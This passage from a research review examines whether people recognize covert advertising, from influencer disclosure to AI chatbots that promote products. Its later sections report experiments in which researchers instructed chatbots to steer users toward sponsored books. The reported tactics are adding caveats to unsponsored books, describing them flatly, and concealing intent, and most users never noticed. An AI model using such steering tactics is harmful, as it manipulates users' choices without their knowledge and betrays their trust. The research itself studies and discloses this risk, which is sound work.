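| Disclosure and persuasion knowledge | .36 | .20 to .46 | 33 |
| Disclosure and the influencer's credibility | .10 | −.19 to .39 | 17 |
| Disclosure and attitude | −.01 | −.09 to .07 | 35 |
| Disclosure and engagement, such as likes and shares | .01 | −.05 to .06 | 23 |
| Disclosure and intention to buy | .06 | −.04 to .16 | 30 |
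| Persuasion knowledge and attitude | −.15 | −.32 to .02 | 22 |
| Credibility and attitude | .55 | .51 to .60 | 89 |

Disclosure clearly raises persuasion knowledge, somewhat more than labels raise recognition on average across all media. But it has no significant average effect on what people think of the product, whether they engage with the post, or whether they intend to buy it.

Pan and colleagues suggest that disclosures activate less persuasion knowledge because followers have grown used to them. That fits poorly with their finding that disclosures do activate it. A simpler explanation is that persuasion knowledge is only weakly linked to attitude. If disclosure affected attitude only through persuasion knowledge, the expected correlation would be about .36 × −.15, or −.05, which is within the interval in the table and would hardly matter to an advertiser.

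Pan and colleagues could not test this route directly. Their path model of how various factors affect followers through persuasion knowledge and credibility leaves out disclosure, because too few studies had measured it together with the other factors. The model addresses parasocial relationships indirectly, through social identity, which here means how far followers identify with the influencer and feel part of that person's community. Followers with a stronger social identity showed less persuasion knowledge (path coefficient −.29). So did those who saw the influencer and brand as a good match (−.20), which is consistent with the research on messages that don't fit.

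The people most attached to an influencer therefore seem the least likely to see a sales motive. The correlation could also arise because people who notice how much an influencer is selling stop identifying with her. In Pan and colleagues' path model, influencers' interaction with followers and personal revelations went with more persuasion knowledge (.20), although the researchers argue that an influencer who talks with followers seems like a friend giving advice and so arouses less.

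### When disclosure raises trust

An average effect near zero can hide gains for some influencers and losses for others. The wide interval for credibility suggests such a mix, and the individual results varied far more than chance would explain. A follower who sees "paid partnership" learns that the influencer has a motive to exaggerate, but also that she was honest about it. Which matters more to the follower depends partly on what they already think of her.

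Pergelova and Hachey ran focus groups and a survey to find out why people who know an influencer is trying to persuade them often don't resist. They identified three conditions: trust in the influencer, a perception that she is transparent, and overconfidence in one's ability to handle influencer advertising. A trusting follower can take the disclosure tag as further proof of good character, while an overconfident one may feel that reading it is enough and keep watching. Overconfidence seems common, since the ASA's *Consumer awareness and understanding of influencer marketing summary report* also found that people who felt sure they could spot such ads did not consistently do so.

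The type of product also matters. In Pan and colleagues' data, disclosure was associated with slightly better attitudes toward products that express the buyer's identity, such as clothes (.12), and slightly worse attitudes toward functional ones, such as household appliances (−.08). People may not mind that a fashion influencer was paid to wear a coat, because they can see for themselves whether they like it, but they can't see whether a heat pump is reliable. The man restoring his house would therefore have more to lose from a disclosure tag than the fashion influencer, and more reason to leave it out.

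Studies of real posts also have mixed results. Ershov and colleagues cite some in which disclosure made influencers lose trust or followers, and others in which it increased engagement for certain influencers. Many such studies treat every untagged post as unpaid. If nearly a fifth of those posts are hidden ads, the studies compare disclosed ads with a mixture of hidden ads and genuine recommendations. Influencers also choose which ads to disclose, and may be most willing to disclose when they expect followers not to mind.

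Trust earned through disclosure can also mislead followers. Most influencers in the European sweep disclosed their ads irregularly or not at all. A follower who has seen an influencer tag three videos as ads may reasonably conclude that he tags all his ads, and that his untagged video about a heat pump is unpaid.

### What trained annotators need to see

In *CHASM*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined what people need to recognize a hidden ad when they look carefully. They collected 4,992 posts without advertising labels from Rednote, a Chinese platform where people share shopping tips and travel stories. Five students who used the platform daily classified 612 of the posts as covert ads, 1,127 as genuine posts about products, and the rest as unrelated to products.

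The students worked from a list of 13 signs. Much of the evidence concerned whether the post gave readers a way to buy, such as a price, a shop's name or a link. Advertisers sometimes put these in a picture, even a mirrored one, or in the comments, where they may also ask readers to message them privately. Covert ads also tended to focus on one brand and exaggerate its strengths, whereas genuine posts often compared competing brands or admitted faults. Sometimes other users had already pointed out in the comments that the post was an ad.

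The students found the task hard even with this list, training and a qualifying test. Zheng and colleagues mixed 50 test questions into the work, and students working alone answered 78% of them correctly. Accuracy rose to 94% when three students voted on each post about a product, but people scrolling through a feed judge posts alone and without a checklist.

The researchers decided the correct answers to the test questions by discussion, without knowing which posts companies had paid for, so the 94% measures agreement with their judgment. If a paid post offered no way to buy, mentioned several brands and admitted a fault or two, the students would probably have classified it as genuine. The heat pump video could easily pass as genuine too. Ershov and colleagues' program has a similar limitation. It learned what hidden ads look like from disclosed ones, so it can miss hidden ads that don't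 resemble them.

Zheng and colleagues also gave the posts to 15 AI models. The table lists hit rates for some of them, along with false alarm rates calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flagged posts that were covert ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | about 34% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | about 13% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | about 6% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on these posts | 73% | about 3% | 78% |

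Gemini 2.5 Pro caught almost every covert ad, but it also flagged a third of the other posts. Among the models without special training, GPT-4o had the best balance between catching covert ads and avoiding false alarms, yet more than half of the posts it flagged were not covert ads. When given the researchers' criteria in more detail, it flagged fewer posts and caught only 67% of the covert ads, while the share of its flags that were correct hardly rose. Training on examples helped much more, even though the model trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B, is small. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

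Zheng and colleagues analyzed 34 of the trained model's errors and found that the most common, accounting for 12, was missing a clue in the comments. The model also did significantly worse when they retrained it without the comments or without the pictures. Comments accumulate after a post goes up, so a post can look like a genuine recommendation at first and an obvious ad later, once somebody has asked where to buy the product and received a link. The influencer's keenest followers tend to see the post first, so they have the least evidence for judging whether it is an ad.

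## Whether recognizing persuasion reduces its effect

Suppose a woman follows a man who posts about restoring his house. She finds a shop link in the comments and realizes that he was advertising a heat pump. Recognizing this protects her only if it changes what she thinks or does. On average, disclosures on influencers' posts did not significantly change people's intention to buy. In the path model of Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, recognition alone had no significant effect on brand attitude.

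*An Examination of the Effects of Activating Persuasion Knowledge on Consumer Response* (2008) points out that marketers who use covert tactics and people who help consumers deal with those tactics both assume that alerted consumers will be less open to them. Few researchers had tested this assumption directly at the time.

### The average effect and what changes it

In their meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), Eisend and Tarrahi pooled studies of how persuasion knowledge affects consumers' reactions. They found that it generally increased coping and led people to evaluate marketers' actions less favorably, but the results varied considerably.

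Persuasion knowledge hurt marketers more when a pitch seemed personalized, when the product was unfamiliar, and when buyers could judge the product only by using it. It also had larger effects on adults than on children and teenagers, and on Americans than on people in the other countries studied. Its effect on sales weakened when shoppers were highly involved in the decision.

These conditions lead to opposing predictions for the woman with the failing boiler. Heat pumps are new to her, and she can't judge one until she has lived with it through a winter, so recognizing the article as an ad should make a large difference. But she is also deeply involved in the decision, which could weaken the effect. Involved buyers may already be checking every claim, so recognition adds little, or they may need information so badly that they accept it from a seller.

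The weaker effect on young people is consistent with a systematic review, *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities*. Seven studies in the review examined whether young people who understand advertising better like the advertised product less, and five found that they do not. Only one of the seven had a low risk of bias. It was among those five, and it found that recognizing commercial intent had no effect on how 13- to 18-year-olds felt about familiar or unfamiliar brands.

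In one of the two exceptions, children with less persuasion knowledge reacted more favorably to an advertised snack, but only if they understood that it was unhealthy. Recognizing that a company wants to sell a snack may give a child little reason to refuse it unless she also thinks the snack is bad in some way. In the terms of the 1994 model, persuasion knowledge may not be of much use without topic knowledge.

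### When recognition helps the persuader

Thinking about an advertiser's tactics can also make a message more believable. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) reports four studies showing that when a persuader used a credible tactic, people who drew on their persuasion knowledge evaluated the persuader and the offer more favorably. For example, a reader who wonders why a manufacturer cites an independent test might conclude that only a company with a good product would risk one.

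Isaac and Grayson argue that this result is consistent with the 1994 model. It also makes the meta-analysis's average harder to interpret. Researchers often use the one-sided prompts that Isaac and Grayson later criticized, so some of the average harm to marketers may appear because the studies focus on the tactics that people have most reason to distrust.

An advertiser could also use suspicion to persuade. Amna Kirmani, one of the researchers behind *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, suggested to the University of Maryland (2008) that an ad could first mention an unnamed study and later reveal that *Consumer Reports* had carried it out. "You want to scare people a little and then reassure them," Kirmani said. Kirmani expected this order to work especially well on people focused on avoiding losses, who had been the quickest to suspect a vague claim. Kirmani based this prediction on the paper's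 experiments, which did not test the order of the two statements.

In *Goal Seeker and Persuasion Sentry* (2004), Kirmani and Campbell described two ways in which people respond to salespeople and other agents. People act as "sentries" when they guard against unwanted influence, for instance by cutting a conversation short or confronting the salesperson. They act as "seekers" when they get the agent to help them reach their own goals, for instance by asking for advice or building a friendly relationship. The same person can do both, even with one salesperson.

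Zayer and Otnes, in *The Use of Persuasion Management Strategies by Identity-Vulnerable Consumers*, applied this typology to urban heterosexual men who shopped for fashion and grooming products. The men used seeker strategies to gain expertise or refine their ideas of masculinity. Zayer and Otnes identified three new seeker strategies and found that the men also used some sentry strategies as seeker strategies. For example, a shopper might bring a friend both to hold off a pushy clerk and to get a second opinion.

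The woman with the boiler could respond as a seeker by phoning the manufacturer, asking hard questions about noise and running costs, and then buying the pump. Recognizing the persuasion could still have helped her, even though she bought the pump.

### Why comparing people who notice with people who do not can mislead

It is hard to tell whether recognition protects people by comparing the opinions of readers who say an article was an ad with those of readers who say it wasn't, because the two groups probably differed before they read it.

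Suppose 100 people read the heat pump article. Half are skeptical of companies and rate the brand 4 out of 7, while the other half are trusting and rate it 5. Recognizing the ad changes nobody's rating, but 30 of the skeptical readers and only 10 of the trusting ones recognize it. The 40 who recognized the ad then give the brand an average of 4.25, against 4.67 among the 60 who did not. Recognition seems to have lowered the rating by 0.42 points, but the gap exists only because skeptical readers were more likely to recognize the ad.

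This selection problem can also hide a benefit of recognizing persuasion. People who already want a heat pump may read the article most closely, making them more likely to spot the ad and to like the product. *Knowledge is Power*, an experiment with native advertising, found that people who understood what kind of content they were reading rated it as more credible, contrary to earlier work. Understanding may have reassured them, but careful or well-informed readers might have found the content more credible even without knowing who had paid for it.

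Several traits could plausibly affect both whether people notice persuasion and whether they resist it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaded people less if they had a high need for cognition, an inclination to think hard. Each standard deviation increase in need for cognition was associated with 3.9 percentage points less persuasion. Expertise in physics, logic or probability did not predict resistance. People who like to think hard may also be more likely to notice that an adviser is pushing them, but their habit of checking arguments could protect them either way. People may also suspect persuasion because they already dislike the message.

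When researchers measure recognition rather than manipulate it, randomly assigning the message does not rule out other differences between people who recognize persuasion and people who don't. *The Effect of Influencer Image Types on Purchase Intention* compared different kinds of influencer pictures and found that the type of picture changed people's persuasion knowledge. Each additional point of persuasion knowledge was associated with a 0.53-point lower intention to buy. The pictures may well have caused the differences in persuasion knowledge, but people who saw the same picture also varied in suspicion for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for product familiarity, brand attitude and purchase frequency, but this cannot remove differences that nobody measured, such as a general dislike of influencers.

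### Experiments that control who is alerted

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning warnings and comparing everyone who was warned with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they noticed anything. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments of this kind, in which people learned they were about to receive a message against their own views. The results below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means warned people were closer to the message's position.

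| When researchers measured attitudes | Comparison group | Difference | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the warning, before the message | People without a warning | 0.37 | 20 |
| After the message | People who received the message without a warning | −0.38 | 17 |
| After the message | People who received neither | 0.21 | 7 |

Warnings reduced persuasion in 16 of the 17 studies in the second row. In the third row, warned people still appear to have moved somewhat toward the message, although the range that allows for differences between studies includes zero. If the two comparisons came from the same experiments, the warnings would have removed a little under two thirds of the message's effect.

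The first row is more surprising because people began to agree with the message before hearing it. They did so mainly when they expected it to come from an expert (0.71), not a peer (−0.04). The shift almost disappeared when experimenters canceled the message. Wood and Quinn argue that people who expect to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing in advance.

Warnings worked best on topics that would soon affect the participants. In one experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, a warning reduced agreement by 1.32 standard deviations when the topic was highly involving, but by only 0.17 when it was not. This seems to contradict Eisend and Tarrahi's finding that involvement weakens the effect of persuasion knowledge. But Wood and Quinn's participants had opinions to defend, and involvement led them to think of counterarguments. Involvement may instead lead a shopper without an opinion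 to study the offer. These results may therefore apply better to political messages than to ads for unfamiliar brands.

Recent experiments with political chatbots also found that warnings partly protected people from persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned a random subset of 3,208 Americans that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warnings reduced attitude change by an estimated 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue had no significant further effect.

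The size of that reduction depends on how one calculates it. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning shifted their attitudes by an average of 8.4 points, and warnings reduced that shift by an average of about 2 points, which suggests a reduction of only a quarter. The averages probably differ because they weight studies and topics differently, but warned people still changed their minds under either calculation.

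In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw no disclosure, some saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and others saw the label along with the chatbot's goal and instructions. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the fuller disclosure.

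The study introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign, and even people who saw no disclosure leaned toward agreeing that the chatbot had tried to persuade them. Their average score for persuasion knowledge was about 4.6 out of 7. The fuller disclosure raised that score by only about half a point, but it halved the shift in attitude. Knowing exactly what a persuader wants may protect people more than a vague sense that someone is being persuasive.

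Not everyone who saw the fuller disclosure noticed or remembered it. Comparing those who remembered it with those who did not would have brought back the selection problem, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used random assignment as an instrument, a source of variation in noticing that is unrelated to people's traits. Of those shown the disclosure, 79.1% recalled it, while 1.4% of those shown only the AI label wrongly recalled seeing it. The disclosure thus raised recall by 77.7 percentage points, and it lowered the average attitude shift by 6.66 points in this analysis. If that whole reduction came from people who recalled the disclosure because they had seen it, the effect on them was 6.66 divided by 0.777, or 8.57 points.

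This calculation assumes that the disclosure had no effect on anyone who failed to recall it. If some people read the disclosure, argued with the chatbot and then forgot what they had read, 8.57 is too high. The estimate also describes people who noticed because of the disclosure, and people who work out a persuader's aims unaided may react differently.

People who have just learned that a chatbot is trying to change their minds may also be reluctant to admit it succeeded. Orchinik and Rand partly addressed this by including a donation decision among the five measures in their first experiment, because giving money to the other side is a costlier signal of a changed mind than moving a slider.

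### Resistance can fade

Most experiments measure attitudes within minutes, but resistance may not last. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín pooled studies in which people received a message along with a reason to discount it, such as an unreliable source. In the sleeper effect, such a message becomes more persuasive over time. One explanation is that people remember the arguments but no longer connect them with the reason for doubt.

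The increase was larger when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong first impression. It was also larger among people who were more able or more motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message. That last result is another reason to doubt that the stronger effect of late labels lasts until a purchase.

### Three different outcomes

A persuasion attempt can influence someone without her noticing, influence her although she notices, or fail because she notices and resists.

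| Outcome | Does the target report persuasion? | Does the attempt change her view? |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed influence | No | Yes |
| Noticed but effective influence | Yes | Yes |
| Noticed and resisted influence | Yes | No |

People's reports of noticing persuasion do not show whether it influenced them. Some chatbot users, for example, noticed steering, in which a chatbot favors an option for a reason other than the user's request, and still moved toward that option. Similarly, if 60% of an article's readers say it was an ad, they may have rejected its claims, accepted them after careful thought, or discounted them too little. The other 40% may have been influenced without knowing it, or the article may have had no effect on them.

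Readers cannot reliably say whether they resisted the article's influence, because they do not know what they would have thought without it. Researchers have to compare them with similar people who never saw the article, which shows the average influence on a group but not on any one person. Even if recognizing the ad does not stop a woman from buying the pump, it allows her to tell a regulator that the article was advertising, which she could not do if she had not noticed.

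## Recognition of product promotion by chatbots

A chatbot can promote a product without most of the cues people use to recognize advertising. Suppose the woman with the failing boiler asks a chatbot which heat pump would suit a small terraced house. The chatbot asks about her radiators and yard, then suggests three pumps. It describes one warmly and at length, warns that the second can be noisy, and mentions the third briefly. She could not tell from reading the warm description whether a manufacturer had paid for it.

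A sponsored article or search result occupies its own space. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that people can scroll past such ads, install software that blocks them, or learn to recognize them. In a conversation, the same AI model answers the question, picks the products and describes them. The paid part may be only a few adjectives and a missing drawback, which can't be visually separated from the rest of the answer.

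A chatbot can also fit its promotion to the conversation by using what the user has just said. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a chat with a participant who liked fantasy and crime novels. The chatbot was steering the participant toward *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story, and away from *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk. It conceded that a fantasy reader might prefer the talking cats, then suggested that trying a different genre could be exciting. When the participant agreed, the chatbot used this openness as another reason to choose *Norwegian Wood*. A printed advertisement for the love story would probably not have interested this participant.

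Users may not know whom a chatbot serves. A shopper knows that a clerk works for the shop, even if she is too busy to think about it. Amazon and Walmart have their own AI shopping assistants, and customers might suspect these of favoring profitable goods. A general chatbot is harder to judge. Someone may have used one for months to draft letters and plan meals, when nobody stood to gain from its suggestions. If the chatbot then started promoting products, the user's beliefs about it would still reflect how it used to behave, like those of a person following an influencer who has just signed a sponsorship contract.

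### Chatbot advertising in late 2026

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a last resort. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that in less than 200 days the ads were earning $1 billion a year on an annualized basis, and presents them as a way to support the free version. In October, the company extended the ads to more countries, bringing the total to 89, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. By then, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI says it keeps the ads separate from ChatGPT's answers and that they do not influence them, according to a Malayalam-language report by Mathrubhumi (2026).

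Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search engine. *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) describes a July analysis in which ads appeared for nearly a third of commercial search terms. In October, Google announced AI Mode ads for ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) lists Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom as the next.

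*Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google promised clear labels but would also start showing Americans ads when they asked follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) found these ads running in early November. Days later, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) described a single answer with four sponsored placements. *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that Google was also preparing ads for Gemini, its separate chatbot app, and planned to use people's conversations to identify when they might want to buy something.

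*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows ads from Microsoft's Bing chatbot and mentions that the company's Copilot used people's chat histories to personalize advertising. Microsoft marked the ads in its chatbots, but Werner and colleagues (2024) saw no consensus on what counts as an advertisement in a conversation or how to make it visible.

OpenAI and Google both say their ads are separate from the answer. If that is accurate, recognizing these ads is much like recognizing a paid search result, which about half of people can do. Product promotion within the answer would be harder to recognize, and neither company says it does this. Outsiders can't easily check, because they would need to see the instructions and records behind the answers. Southern reports that advertisers were rarely among the sources for AI Mode's answers. This is modest evidence that the ads and answers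 are separate, but an answer can favor a product without citing the company that makes it.

The experiments on steering therefore test what chatbots could do if a company instructed them to promote products, and whether their users would notice.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose an e-book from a catalog of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers' software randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and people choosing without influence would have picked one about 20% of the time.

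Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others chatted with an AI assistant that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalog's description under each. For the remaining participants, the researchers also instructed the assistant to persuade people to choose the sponsored book and let it write the descriptions. Some of these participants saw no sponsorship label, some saw a label and a warning, and the rest used an assistant that concealed its intent.

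Each person in a chat condition talked with one of five leading models of the time, three American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). Results did not differ significantly between models within any condition, so they don't depend on one company's product.

Afterwards, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books the assistant or search page had seemed to favor. About 400 people took part in each condition.

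| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
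| Chat with persuasion and concealed intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy reflects both whether people noticed bias and whether they knew which books it favored. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Someone who named four books, one of them sponsored, would score 25%, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

Imagine 1,000 people chatting with the persuasive assistant. About 223 of them report bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they name are sponsored. The other 777 score zero. The average over everybody is 0.223 × 0.801, or 17.9%. (In some other rows the product is slightly off, because the researchers averaged the results across the five models.)

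The 22.3% who reported bias is therefore a better figure to compare with recognition rates for sponsored articles, because the 17.9% is not the share of people who recognized the promotion. Of those who reported bias, 80.1% had noticed the actual promotion. The score is low mainly because many people noticed nothing, and much less because some suspected the wrong book.

People who reported no bias on the search page or in the neutral chat had very little bias to notice. On the search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the neutral chat did not differ significantly from the search page. Replacing the search page with a conversation barely increased the choice of sponsored books until the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade.

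With that instruction, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 34.4 percentage points higher than in the neutral chat, so the persuasion must have led at least 34 in every 100 people to choose one. Only about 22 in 100 reported bias. Even if all of them were influenced, at least 12 in 100 were influenced without reporting it, and the true number is probably higher.

Inexperience is unlikely to explain why so few participants noticed the promotion, since three quarters of them used AI assistants at least a few times a week and 61% had a college degree. They rated the overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral assistant and the persuasive one, compared with 3.85 for the search page. People who judge a chatbot by how pleasant and useful it seems would therefore have no reason to suspect the persuasive one.

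Concealment made the promotion less effective and harder to notice. When the assistant concealed its intent, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, about 20 percentage points fewer than when it was openly enthusiastic but still twice the rate expected by chance. Only 14.6% reported bias, a rate not significantly different from those for the search page and the neutral chat.

### A label on the recommended book

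In the labeled condition, people learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each promoted book. This was far more warning than most advertising labels give, but 55.5% of people still chose a promoted book.

This is 5.7 points lower than without the label, which could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of about 4, so they don't show that the label was useless. Salvi and colleagues recruited the labeled group two weeks after the unlabeled one, which makes the comparison a little less reliable than if they had assigned people to both groups at the same time. They can be fairly confident that most of the persuasive effect remained with the label.

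Only 39.9% of the labeled group reported any bias, although the researchers had told them about the promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but did not use it to judge the chatbot's arguments. Another explanation is that the word "bias" may have misled people. Someone who knew which book was sponsored might have answered no because they thought the chatbot had been open about it. Amazeen and Wojdynski had a similar problem when they asked about "advertising" and some readers apparently thought of banners. The 39.9% is therefore a poor measure of how many people saw the label, and the share who still chose sponsored books is more informative.

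The chatbot promoted the sponsored books in nearly the same ways when they were labeled, and sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Labeling the paid book is of limited use to a reader who still relies on the chatbot's description of the other four.

Warnings worked better in the experiments with political chatbots than in the book experiment, perhaps because people are more likely to have an opinion to defend about politics than about an unfamiliar novel. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fuller disclosure also included the chatbot's goal and instructions. Participants in the book experiment learned only that the assistant would promote some products, and had to work out for themselves how this affected its advice.

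### The choice between the book and a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take one dollar instead. In each condition, 30% to 39% kept the book, and the differences between conditions were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasive assistant created genuine conviction, because participants whose choices it had influenced were about as likely to keep their book as other participants.

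The result is weaker evidence than it appears that participants wanted the books they chose. Books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average, yet more than six in ten participants in every condition preferred a dollar to the book. The figures also combine people who chose sponsored books with people who chose others. They are still evidence against the idea that steering left people with books they didn't want, because if it had, more of the steered participants should have taken the money.

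The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by 5.2 points after open persuasion, 5.0 after persuasion with labels, and 5.2 after concealed persuasion. In the open persuasion condition, 26 people who had kept the book now took the dollar, and five switched the other way. About one in six of those who had first kept the book gave it up. Most people did not change their choice, perhaps because they had come to like the sound of the book, or because knowing about the sponsorship gave them no better idea of what to read.

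The fall in the labeled condition is revealing because those participants already knew which books were sponsored. They learned afterwards how hard the assistant had promoted those books. In terms of the persuasion knowledge model, the label let them recognize the promotion, and the debriefing helped them understand its intent more fully.

People who had used the neutral chat also became less willing to keep their books, by 3.2 points, though that assistant had only put the sponsored book first. Among people who had used the search page, the drop was 1.2 points and could have been due to chance. People may expect commercial rankings from a search engine but resent them from an adviser. The difference between the two drops is too small to prove this, but OpenAI and Google would have reason to worry about such resentment if their users discovered steering in answers.

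### How the assistant made one book look best

Salvi and colleagues also had three AI models classify the assistant's book descriptions, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed it was present. Under open persuasion, the assistant used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. It tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often, but outright false praise was rare.

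The chatbot treated the unsponsored books differently in less conspicuous ways. It added caveats or warnings to them 55 points more often than to sponsored books, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

Playing down the unsponsored books predicted people's choices best. The researchers' statistical model predicts that a reader would be 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book if the assistant added caveats to every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than if it treated all the books alike. The predicted increase was 18.9 points for describing the unsponsored books flatly and 11.8 points for linking the sponsored books to the reader's tastes. Lavish praise had no significant association with choice.

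Praise may still have been effective, but the assistant praised nearly every sponsored book, so there were too few conversations without praise for comparison. The assistant also chose its tactics based on what people wrote. A reader who hesitated between two books may have prompted more caveats and may also have been easier to persuade. When the researchers added measures such as description length to the analysis, the results for caveats and flat descriptions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This may be because flat descriptions are usually short, so the measures overlap.

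If playing down the alternatives does persuade people, it helps explain why so few of them notice the promotion. People expect an advertisement to praise its product, and careful readers discount that praise, but a warning about another product looks like candor. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, trained annotators took admitted faults and comparisons between brands as signs that a social media post was genuine. A steering chatbot can include both, provided it only mentions faults in products it isn't paid to promote.

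To notice that a chatbot is favoring one product, a user would have to compare how it treated every option, including the ones she had already lost interest in. A user choosing a heat pump, for example, might check the chatbot's warm description of the pump it recommends for exaggeration and find none. Its remark that another pump is noisy could also be true, but she still would not know that the recommended pump was just as loud.

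### Steering that most people noticed

An earlier experiment found a much higher rate of recognition. In January 2024, Werner and colleagues had 528 people in the United Kingdom chat for up to ten minutes with an assistant based on GPT-4 about two novels by Haruki Murakami, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers instructed the assistant to favor the first novel with half of the participants and the second with the other half, without lying about either. Participants then said which book they would want to buy.

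Participants were about 36 percentage points more likely to choose a given novel when the assistant favored it than when it favored the other. Asked afterwards, 61% correctly said that the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of those knew which book it had favored. The steering still had a significant effect on the people who noticed it. The effect seemed somewhat larger among those who did not notice, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups may have differed in other ways from the start.

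The 61% from this experiment and the 22% from the experiment with the large catalog can both be right, because participants in the two experiments did different tasks and answered different questions.

| | Werner and colleagues | Salvi and colleagues, open persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Question an assistant for up to ten minutes, then make a hypothetical purchase | Find a book to receive after the study |
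| Options | Two novels by the same author | Five recommendations at a time from 5,495 books |
| What people knew beforehand | The assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books | Nothing about promoted books |
| Question | Was the assistant trying to influence the choice toward a particular book? | Did the participant notice any bias? |
| Reward for a correct answer | £2 | None |
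| Answered yes | 61% | 22% |

A preference is fairly easy to see when there are only two books. The assistant mentioned the novel it favored about 15 times in a conversation and the other about 9 times. In the larger experiment, each new request brought five new books, so people would have had to notice that the assistant favored one title in every set. Many were presumably looking for something to read and paid little attention to the books they had already rejected.

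The instructions in Werner and colleagues' experiment also led participants to think about a seller's motive, and doing so had made busy buyers more suspicious in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments. Werner and colleagues then asked about influence toward one book, which nearly described what had happened, and the reward encouraged participants to think back over the conversation. A question about "any bias" is vaguer and sounds more like an accusation.

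Knowing about the promotion can't account for the whole gap. People in the labeled condition of the larger experiment also knew about it, and only 39.9% of them reported bias. The wording of the question and the number of options probably account for much of the rest. The newer models may also have been better at promoting a book without seeming to, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

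Neither figure is a good estimate for people shopping at home. They face many products, as in the larger experiment, and usually have no instructions that mention a seller. They also don't answer a questionnaire afterward, so even 22% seems too high. The 61% figure is a better guide to what people can notice when they have a reason to look. It may be too high even for that, because every participant used an assistant that steered them, and the researchers did not measure how many would have suspected a neutral one.

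### Brands that look like helpful suggestions

People often use chatbots for tasks where they don't expect to buy anything. Tang and colleagues studied ads in this setting with 179 people in the United States who believed they were assessing a chatbot's personality. The participants asked it for things like a story, a meal plan or a cover letter, then used it as they liked for a few minutes. The chatbot resembled ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. It worked relevant products into its answers for some participants, and for some of those participants, each answer with an ad had a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right.

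About half of the people shown the label did not notice it, although the chatbot mentioned advertised products almost eight times in an average conversation. No more than four people clicked on the label, which would have opened an explanation. More people asked the chatbot why it was showing ads or told it to stop. If people take all their questions to the chatbot, a link in the corner is a poor place for a disclosure.

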